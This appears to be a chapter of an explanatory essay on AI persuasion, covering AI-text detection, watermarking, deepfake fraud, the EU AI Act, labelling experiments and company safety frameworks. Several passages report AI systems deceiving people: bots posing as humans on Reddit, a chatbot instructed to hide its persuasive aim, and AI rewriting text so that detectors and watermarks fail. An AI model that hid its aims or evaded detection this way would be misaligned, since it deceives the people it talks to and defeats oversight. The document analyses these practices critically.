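Relying on an unreliable sign can harm people who have done nothing wrong. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) examines a similar problem for autistic writers. It used a detector from 2019, so its results don't describe today's detectors. But it cites a 2024 survey that found two-thirds of American teachers regularly used AI detectors.

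Even a small error rate matters when most people are honest. If 100 students each write ten essays without AI, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts will produce about ten false accusations. When fakes are rare, a smaller share of the items a detector flags are fake. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI. If ten of 1,000 photographs were fake, it would flag all ten and about 225 real ones, so only about 4% of the flagged photographs would be fake.

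Beliefs about detection can go out of date too. In May 2023 a lecturer at Texas A&M University–Commerce asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, and withheld grades when it said it had. ChatGPT had no way of knowing, and the university later cleared several of the students. Three years later, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Its author was cleared of misconduct, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier models need only one text* that *Granta* was only a few months too early, because the best models can now judge well whether AI wrote a text.

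Signs of authenticity, such as a familiar face or voice, can also make people trust a fake. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong suspected fraud when he received a message asking for secret payments. He then joined a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and other colleagues. Their faces and voices persuaded him that the request was real, and he sent about $25 million.

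### Can people and software keep relearning?

People can learn new signs, at least for a while. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training helped analysts tell real images from AI ones. On Reddit, members of r/RealOrAI examine suspicious images and videos together. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) suggests that such a group may succeed where individuals fail, though its title adds "for now". As with Russell's panel of experts, one member may notice what another misses.

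But this takes continual effort. In Loth and colleagues' study, people improved over their first 15 to 20 judgements and got worse after about 30, apparently because they were tired. Pavão found little improvement when people repeated the test. The experts in Russell's study kept up to date because they worked with AI text for a living, which most readers don't.

Software has recently improved much faster. Desai and colleagues asked 72 models released since July 2024 who had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o correctly identified who had written the wording 55% of the time, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram each caught about 97% of documents written entirely by AI. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents,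 and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the comparison doesn't particularly favour its product.

Detection can improve while AI writing also improves because software can combine many weak signs. Suppose there are 100 independent features, each found in 60% of AI texts and 40% of human ones. One feature on its own gives a reader only 60% confidence. But a text with 60 of the features and without the other 40 is

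(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁶⁰ × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

times as likely to come from AI. Real features overlap, so the true figure would be much lower, but removing one favourite word would still make little difference. Developers would have to remove many small differences at once.

Software detection is weaker where people and AI write together. When a person had the ideas and AI wrote or polished the text, the best models in the small sample recognised the AI wording about 80% of the time. Some of those texts had only a few changed words, so the right answer isn't obvious. Detectors can also fail when a new model appears. In Russell's study, the detector GPTZero caught every article by GPT-4o, but only 77% of those by o1-pro, and only 47% when o1-pro disguised its style. Anyone with access to a detector can keep rewriting a text until it passes.

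Better detection reduces privacy because the same models can often identify human authors by their style. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

AI can also hide the signs of persuasion, which readers might look for instead, whoever wrote the text. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) had AI rewrite human-written persuasive texts to make the persuasion less obvious. Models then scored about 20% lower at recognising persuasion in the rewrites than in the originals.

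### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer deliberately adds to AI output, so it doesn't disappear just because the model gets better. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a simple version for text in 2023. Before the model writes each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green word. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green words:

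score = (green words − half of all words) ÷ √(all words ÷ 4)

In a 200-word text, a human writer would use about 100 green words by chance. A text with 140 scores 5.7, which fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach. If someone paraphrases the text and only 110 green words remain, the score falls to 1.4, which about one in 12 human texts would reach.

Watermarks fail when someone rewrites or translates the text. They also need the developer's cooperation, and someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, so a text without one may still come from AI. Google adds watermarks to its models' output, but *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* notes that OpenAI had not released such a tool for text. OpenAI said it worried that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers.

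A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from and how someone made or changed it. The main standard is C2PA, which several camera makers and AI companies support. The camera or editing program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret digital key. The viewer's software recalculates the code and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the contents since, the codes won't match. A forger would still need the key to sign a fake, however realistic it was.

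Loth and colleagues recommend provenance records because readers are so poor at recognising AI text, although they didn't test whether such records help. Screenshots don't keep these records, and many websites delete them when someone uploads a file. Most genuine pictures have no record, so a missing one proves little. A valid signature doesn't show that a scene is real either, because someone can photograph a fake on a screen. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that should not have qualified. Laws that require labels on AI content depend on methods like provenance records.

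### Checking through a second channel

Someone who gets a suspicious call can hang up and ring the supposed caller back on a number they already have. This works however good the imitation is, because the impostor doesn't control that number. At Arup, a call to the real finance chief would probably have exposed the fraud.

A question that only the real person could answer can serve the same purpose. In July 2024 a Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the company's CEO, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

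These checks can fail if the criminal has taken over the person's email or phone account, or has found the answer to the question online. They are little use for a video of a politician, since most viewers can't ring the politician. Viewers can look for other recordings of the same event or for reports from journalists who were there, but if the fake shows a private conversation, there may be nothing to compare it with.

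## Rules written for one generation of AI

Rules can go out of date, just as signs of AI authorship can, because lawmakers have to describe AI as they know it when they write. The pacing problem is that technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it. Gary Marchant and his co-editors popularized the term with a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that the law was also to blame, because statutes treat technology as if it stood still and legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to revise them.

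David Collingridge described a related dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody yet understands its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This dilemma applies even to technologies that develop slowly.

When a medium keeps improving, both halves of the dilemma can apply at once. Regulators know a fair amount about how GPT-4o persuades people, but much less about its successors. Meanwhile, so many people already rely on chatbots that the technology is no longer easy to change.

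### An AI law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, for example, while makers of spam filters would have almost no obligations. A general chatbot doesn't fit this scheme well, because the same model can mark an essay, discuss a rash and write a campaign speech. During the negotiations, which ended in December 2023, EU governments and the European Parliament added separate rules for general-purpose models. They also expanded the list of high-risk uses to include AI intended to influence how people vote.

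The Act applies in stages. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments of July 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Labelling duties in Article 50, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
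| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI output by systems that were on the market before August, and a ban on AI that generates sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those intended to influence votes |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need for the high-risk rules were late. According to the European Commission, the standards bodies had missed an August 2025 deadline. American campaigns were already using chatbots to text voters in 2026, but the EU's high-risk rules won't apply to a system built for that purpose until more than six and a half years after the Commission published its draft.

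The same amendment shows that lawmakers can sometimes move faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it became law the following July. It also included the new ban on sexual deepfakes, because "nudification" apps had spread since the original Act. Lawmakers probably found the ban easier to agree on because few people would defend such apps, whereas persuading voters is a normal part of politics.

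### Counting training operations

General-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" have extra obligations under the Act, such as testing for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, meaning individual calculations. A common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in training

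Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 7.2 × 10²³ training operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet in the 2025 British experiments, reply selection made this model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Reply selection happens while people use the model, so it doesn't add to the model's training operations, although the second model that scores the draft replies needs some training of its own.

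The threshold made more sense in 2023, when developers got most of their gains from larger training runs. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* reported that better reasoning methods let the company improve its models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines leave a similar gap for companies that adapt someone else's model. Such a company generally takes on a developer's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, a third is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Training it further on 100 million fragments of persuasive conversation would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, about one 50,000th of that threshold.

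The Act provides ways around a poor threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a smaller model on other grounds, including how many people use it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission's help desk has said a model's autonomy and use of tools may also be decisive. The number of users is especially relevant to persuasion, because influence depends on reach as well as capability.

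### The ban on manipulation

The 2021 draft banned AI that used subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The final Act also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques. The ban applies if the techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

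This wording doesn't depend on how the AI works, so a new model generation doesn't make it obsolete. Uuk notes that the Commission's help desk applies it to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and says developers may need to build in safeguards from the start.

But the conditions are hard to meet. A chatbot that changes someone's vote with a one-sided selection of true facts probably doesn't break the rule, and it is unclear whether voting differently counts as significant harm. Manipulative tactics also don't always work, as Google DeepMind found when it tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy. A regulator might therefore have plenty of manipulative messages as evidence but be unable to show that they had any effect.

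### The labelling duties

Article 50 of the Act includes three main duties for chatbots and AI-generated content:

- Developers of chatbots must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish a deepfake, or text on a matter of public interest, must label it. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

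A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the second and third duties. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). According to the Commission, companies that sign can use the code's measures to show that they comply, while others have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed (European Commission, 2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not xAI.

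The code has already changed what companies do. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, and Uuk reports that other signatories will add their own watermarks. But watermarking can make very short texts worse, so the experts who drafted the code set a minimum length of 200 text fragments, or roughly 150 words. Most campaign text messages to voters are shorter than that.

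### Do labels make AI less persuasive?

A label can be useful even if it doesn't affect persuasion, since people may want to know who wrote something. But lawmakers also hope that labels will make people more careful. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Each participant read an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

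The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. The effect differed by 0.11 points between the group that saw an AI label and the group that saw no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so the label probably changed the effect by less than two points in either direction. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. However, calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust, and the results reflect how Americans saw AI in 2024.

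In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in live conversations. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that used a GPT-5.6 model. It argued for one of 60 policies on which people in the 2025 British experiments had been fairly easy to persuade. Everyone talked to the same chatbot, but the on-screen display varied.

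| What participants saw | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| The EU's "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The EU label made no meaningful difference, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% said so afterwards. The fuller notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the policy it would argue for and the instruction to hide its aim. People who read this notice argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. That fits the earlier evidence that AI persuades partly because people argue less with a machine.

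The fuller notice gave several pieces of information at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim may have had a larger effect than learning the aim itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may get used to such notices and that whoever runs the chatbot could write a misleading one.

It is also uncertain how well the notice would work against a more persuasive model. For a model that moved people by 20 points without the notice, the remaining effect would be 10 points if the notice always halves the effect, or about 13 if it always removes about 6.8 points, the estimate in this experiment.

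Other studies have found that AI labels do reduce persuasion, and the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes this as a common finding. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things, since people can rate a source as less competent and still change their minds. Labels may also do harm. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this.

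Labels seem more useful on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. In their first experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

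Images and arguments probably differ because a picture is evidence that something happened. Someone who learns that AI made the picture loses that evidence, but an argument about the minimum wage is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. The duty to label deepfakes may therefore stay useful longer than the duty for chatbots, which dates from the 2021 draft, when a user might more easily have mistaken a chatbot for a person.

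### Two American laws

The US Congress did not pass two 2023 bills that would have required labels on AI content, as Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes. Some states acted earlier.

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote through deception. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law is based on the assumption that a bot's power comes from passing as human. That assumption fit the fake social media accounts of the 2016 election, and it would fit the AI accounts that posed on Reddit as a trauma counsellor and other people. But a chatbot that introduces itself as a virtual assistant complies with the law and may still be more persuasive than a champion debater.

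The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, automatic. It is less clear whether this covers an account where a campaign worker sends the first text and then lets AI take over.

In the same year, Texas made it a crime to create a deceptive deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. In January 2024, a political consultant used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice in automated calls urging New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The Texas law would not have covered those calls, because its definition of a deepfake was limited to video.

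A broader law may still fail in court. California's 2024 law on deceptive election content covered audio as well as images and video, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating freedom of speech.

### OpenAI's persuasion threshold

AI companies have their own rules about when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each with levels from low to critical. A model at the critical level for persuasion could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion.

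OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the AI to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the relevant ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
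5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion by applying its rules for how models behave, restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigating misuse.

Critics told *Fortune* that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation for detecting deepfakes, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution argued that OpenAI was ignoring people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children.

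The evidence since then supports some of OpenAI's reasoning but not all of it. Persuasion fits the fifth criterion badly, because most of AI's effect on attitudes in the 2026 experiments had faded months later, and opponents can reply. A shift of 13 points on a policy question is also hard to connect with thousands of deaths. But persuasion clearly meets the second criterion, since researchers have measured it in tens of thousands of people. It may also meet the fourth, because no tool in 2021 could hold a million persuasive conversations at once.

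Restrictions on use don't depend on how persuasive a model is, so they won't become obsolete when a better model appears. But they work only against customers OpenAI catches, and they would not stop the company from releasing an unusually persuasive model.

OpenAI soon accepted a related commitment. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August that OpenAI was among the first 26 or so companies to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this requirement.

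### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches the critical level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026, keeps manipulation as a category (Google, 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework*).

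Google tests a model before its first release and sets an "alert threshold" meant to warn that the model may reach the critical level before the next full test. After each round of post-training, it also checks whether the model's abilities have changed enough to require another full assessment. This check could in principle detect a change like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o, which a count of training operations would miss.

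In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation, although the same model changed people's minds in Google DeepMind's experiments. The critical level requires harm on a severe scale, so a model below it may still be very persuasive by ordinary standards. Version 3.1 introduced lower warning levels for some other risks, including biological weapons, but not for manipulation.

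Competition could also weaken the companies' rules. When Google decides whether a risky model is safe enough to release, it may consider that other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm publicly that the risks had changed. Uuk reports that the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

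### Designs meant to last

Lawmakers have several ways to write rules that remain useful when AI changes, but all of them have costs.

| Design | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-neutral duty | The EU's ban on manipulative techniques | Vague until courts and regulators interpret it |
| Capability trigger | Google's critical level for manipulation | Depends on good tests and on who sets the level |
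| Delegated update | The Commission's power to change the 10²⁵ threshold | Less public debate, and more openings for lobbying |
| Sunset clause | England's press licensing law of 1662 | Useful protections can lapse too |
| Standing evaluators | The EU's AI Office | Expensive, and dependent on access to models |

A technology-neutral duty specifies a result, such as not deceiving people, without mentioning a particular technology. The EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes partly works this way. A system that isn't intended to produce such images is still illegal if it can foreseeably do so and its developer has not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, those precautions should match the state of the art, so the standard rises as safety methods improve. But a company can't be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and small companies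 are the least able to afford a court case to find out.

Capability triggers are the most direct answer to the pacing problem, because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of its size or release date. They are harder to design for persuasion than for a skill like finding software flaws. If a law applied extra duties to any chatbot that moved attitudes by more than 12 points, a developer could stay under the threshold by testing the chatbot on issues where people rarely change their minds, or with a prompt that works poorly for that model, such as the information prompt for GPT-5. A workable trigger would have to specify the issues, the audience and the prompts, and someone would have to pay for a new experiment with thousands of people for every important release.

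Delegated updates let an agency change the details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. In the EU, Parliament and the national governments usually have three months to object to a change. This is much faster than the ordinary procedure, but it helps only if the original law lets the agency change the right detail. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold for training operations, for example, but training operations would still not be a good measure of persuasion.

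A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Parliament renewed England's temporary press licensing law of 1662 several times, then let it lapse. That was good for the press, but an industry could use the same mechanism to end a rule that protects the public by persuading legislators to do nothing. Compulsory review is a milder version: the AI Act requires the Commission to reconsider its list of banned practices regularly, but the bans stay in force in the meantime.

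Standing evaluators are permanent teams that test new models as they appear. UK AI Security Institute researchers helped run the 2025 persuasion experiments, so they already have some of the necessary methods. Evaluators can notice a change that no law anticipated, but they need permission to test models before release and salaries competitive with those at AI companies. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 calls for the AI Office to have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

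Disclosing a chatbot's purpose is another option that doesn't depend on the model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor and, in some cases, explain why someone is seeing them. Those rules don't currently cover chatbots, and Google and Meta both stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, saying the rules were unworkable.

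### Is general law enough?

Some people think AI needs few new laws because fraud, impersonation and election interference are already illegal. These laws apply to whoever does the harm, regardless of which model they used. The criminals who used deepfakes against Arup committed fraud, and it would still have been fraud if they had used a better model.

The fake Biden calls show that old laws can also work quickly, without a legislature first having to define deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days after the calls that AI-generated voices counted as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. It then fined the consultant $6 million under rules against falsifying caller ID. But a New Hampshire jury acquitted him in 2025 of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

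General law is much weaker against persuasion that involves no fraud. American courts have struck down state laws against lying in political campaigns, so a false claim about a candidate's policies is often legal whether a person or a chatbot makes it. Misleading someone with selected true facts is legal almost everywhere. Fraud also usually requires intent, and an assistant's political slant may be accidental.

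Much of this gap is deliberate. A law strong enough to stop one-sided but honest persuasion by chatbots could also restrict campaign speeches, newspaper editorials and charity appeals. Requiring a campaign to disclose its chatbot's purpose is less restrictive, since the chatbot may still argue for the campaign's position. Disclosure would not address an assistant with an accidental slant, because there is no hidden purpose to disclose. Finding such a slant requires someone to keep testing the assistant, including after each update.

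## Which lessons from earlier media depend on a fixed capability

AI's continued improvement casts doubt only on the lessons from earlier media that worked because the medium's capability stayed the same. Identifying those lessons requires knowing why each one worked. Similarly, a law against fraud still applies when a new model comes out, but a threshold based on the number of operations used in training can be out of date within a few years.

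### What an argument from historical analogy needs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that a further fact about one is plausibly true of the other. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that there might be life on other planets, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several also have moons. But a planet can share all these features with the Earth and still be lifeless.

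Arguments from print often rely on similarities that don't explain why print turned out well. The reasoning is that AI, like print, is spreading fast, frightening people in authority and giving new groups a voice, so it will probably turn out well too.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities must be causally connected to the conclusion, and the two things must not differ in anything essential to that connection. The encyclopedia describes the causal condition as too strict, because people sometimes draw good analogies before they know the cause. In 1749, for example, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. But Franklin could test his prediction with an experiment. Someone who relies on a historical analogy usually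 has to act before seeing whether it holds, so knowing the cause matters more.

The two media can be analogous without looking alike. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations among different things, whether or not those things are similar.

Qadri and colleagues offer a way to make such comparisons precise by asking which human activity a technology changes (its site), by what logic it organises that activity, and through what technical mechanism. The site matters because one technology can affect different activities in unrelated ways. The telegraph sped up the news, and in commodity markets it also gave rise to modern financial speculation. Likewise, someone who calls AI the new printing press may be thinking of persuading voters or of looking up facts. When used to persuade voters, a press delivers one author's fixed text to many readers, whereas a chatbot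 composes a different reply for each.

These questions are about a technology at one moment. Testing the argument from continued improvement also means asking whether the mechanism behind a lesson would still work if the medium kept getting better at persuading.

### Audiences learn to read a new medium

Jeff Jarvis says in a World Economic Forum interview that print took until about 1600 to become commonplace, and that people then stopped seeing it as a technology and paid attention to what they could do with it. People may learn about a new medium in the way Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model describes, where those who meet a tactic often enough come to recognise it and ask what the persuader wants.

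A well-known example is the Lumière brothers' fifty-second film of a train pulling into a station, which supposedly sent its first audiences running from their seats. Loiperdinger (2011) treats the film as part of cinema's founding myth, and Atlas Obscura's *Did a Silent Film About a Train Really Cause Audiences to Stampede?* reports that he found no hard evidence of a stampede. If the first audiences did not flee, they had less to learn about film than the story implies.

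Some of what audiences learn is useful only while a medium's capability stays fixed, such as the knowledge that AI draws six fingers or overuses "delve". It remains useful to know that a campaign's chatbot is meant to win votes, however good the chatbot gets. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, points to the long history of manipulated photographs as a precedent for deepfakes. People can know that photographs are sometimes faked without being able to spot a fake, and better fakes don't make that knowledge obsolete. But it only gives them a reason to be careful and doesn't help them judge a particular picture.

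More seriously, persuaders can exploit what an audience has learned. Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, presented a Martian invasion partly as news flashes. American listeners had become used to real news interrupting programmes during the European war scare a few weeks earlier, and Welles exploited this, according to the BBC's *The Halloween myth of the War of the Worlds panic*. As a model gets better at imitation, it can copy more of the conventions that people have learned to trust.

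### Trust comes to rest on institutions

In 1470 the translator Niccolò Perotti was so annoyed by a bad edition of Pliny that he asked the Pope to appoint a learned censor to check texts before they were printed. Jarvis thinks Perotti really wanted editors and publishers, which print didn't yet have. On this view, readers came to trust print because someone with a reputation to lose had chosen and checked the text.

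Habgood-Coote makes a similar argument about recordings. People can learn from a video partly because those who make and publish videos mostly follow social norms for doing so. Deepfakes break those norms, as doctored photographs did. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* therefore presents deepfakes as the latest episode in an old debate about manipulated recordings.

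This lesson about reputation doesn't require the medium's capability to stay fixed, because a newspaper's reputation doesn't depend on how convincing forgeries look. The lesson depends more on how much material editors can handle. Jarvis says that publishing and editing can't cope with the amount of speech online, and that people may have to rely for a while on individuals they know to be honest. A newspaper can vouch for its own stories without checking everything online, but those stories may become a smaller share of what people read.

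Rini's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* raises an objection that does involve rising capability. People have good reason to trust what others tell them partly because a recording might expose a lie. A minister who denies having said something has to consider that someone may have filmed it. If convincing fakes are common, the minister can dismiss the film as fake, which weakens one of the pressures that keep institutions honest.

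Rini is probably right that this would be a loss, but the history of print suggests that institutions could survive it. Printers, booksellers and learned societies built their reputations long before sound recording or photography existed. But that took generations, and people who already rely on recordings might not adjust any faster.

### Early fears are exaggerated

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, gives a bold version of this lesson, claiming that once a technology is in mass use, early concerns about it prove overinflated and then inaccurate. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes many such concerns. Many parents today would be very glad to find their children listening to a radio play, but in 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely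 addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared their habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking.

Orben divides the cycle into four stages. People begin to worry about a new technology, often because they assume that it affects everyone in the same way. Politicians gain attention by sharing the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have little theory to build on, so they repeat the basic questions asked about the previous technology. Before they have good answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

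Jarvis adds that the first stage keeps recurring partly because of the third-person effect, people's belief that propaganda and advertising work on everybody except themselves.

The supposed panic over *The War of the Worlds* is the best-documented exaggeration. Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reviewed the evidence in Slate (2013). A ratings service telephoned 5,000 households during the broadcast, and only 2% were listening to the play. None said they were listening to the news. In 1940 the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that about a million people had been frightened, but he relied on a survey taken six weeks after the broadcast, following sensational newspaper stories, and counted people who were merely excited or disturbed as panicked. Even on a generous reading, Pooley and Socolow (2018) estimate in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News* that fewer than 50 people fled outside,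 in a country of about 130 million.

The newspapers' motive for exaggerating is less certain. Pooley and Socolow say the newspapers wanted to discredit radio, a rival that was taking their advertising. According to The Daily Beast's *The War of the Worlds Panic Is a Myth*, the author A. Brad Schwartz doubts this because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity.

The habit of exaggerating a medium's power doesn't depend on the medium, so people may well be exaggerating the power of AI now. But an exaggerated fear can become accurate if the medium improves. Suppose people believe that a conversation with a chatbot shifts opinions by 10 points for months, when the true figure is about 2, as it was in the 2026 experiments with expert persuaders. Their estimate will still be five times too high in fifty years if the medium never improves, but it will become accurate if the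 lasting effect rises to 10 points.

Past false alarms about media can't show what happens when a medium's persuasive capability keeps improving. According to Orben, the number of American radio sets grew from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940, while people worried about radio's effects. The lesson that such worries were exaggerated has therefore survived a large increase in reach. But more sets and stronger transmitters didn't make a given script more convincing, and there is no good evidence that the average broadcast became much more persuasive after 1938. A finding that radio drama did little harm in one decade was still a fair guide to the next, but a similar finding about GPT-4o would be a much weaker guide to its successors.

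Orben's work also weakens the claim that the old fears were false. In the cases she discusses, people stopped worrying because something newer had come along, not because evidence had reassured them. That can happen whether or not the original worry was justified. She also expects that someone will sooner or later invent a harmful technology, and wants researchers to be able to recognise it quickly.

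Some fears of radio were also partly correct. Although the Martian invasion broadcast in 1938 was fictional, people at the time had reason to worry about dictators using radio. Origins' *Orson Welles's "War of the Worlds" Radio Broadcast* points out that Hitler and Mussolini had both used radio effectively to rally support. The research on German radio supports this, at least for the election of March 1933.

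### The worst harm comes before adaptation

Jarvis admits that print brought trouble, including peasant wars and the Thirty Years' War, but says that people eventually learned to use it for society's benefit. By his count, the internet in 2023 was at about the year 1480 in the history of print. He finds this comforting because "it means we have time".

In a 1998 RAND paper that Jarvis cites, James Dewar concluded that countries which tried to control the press fell behind, and that it is better to reach a technology's unintended consequences quickly so that people can deal with them.

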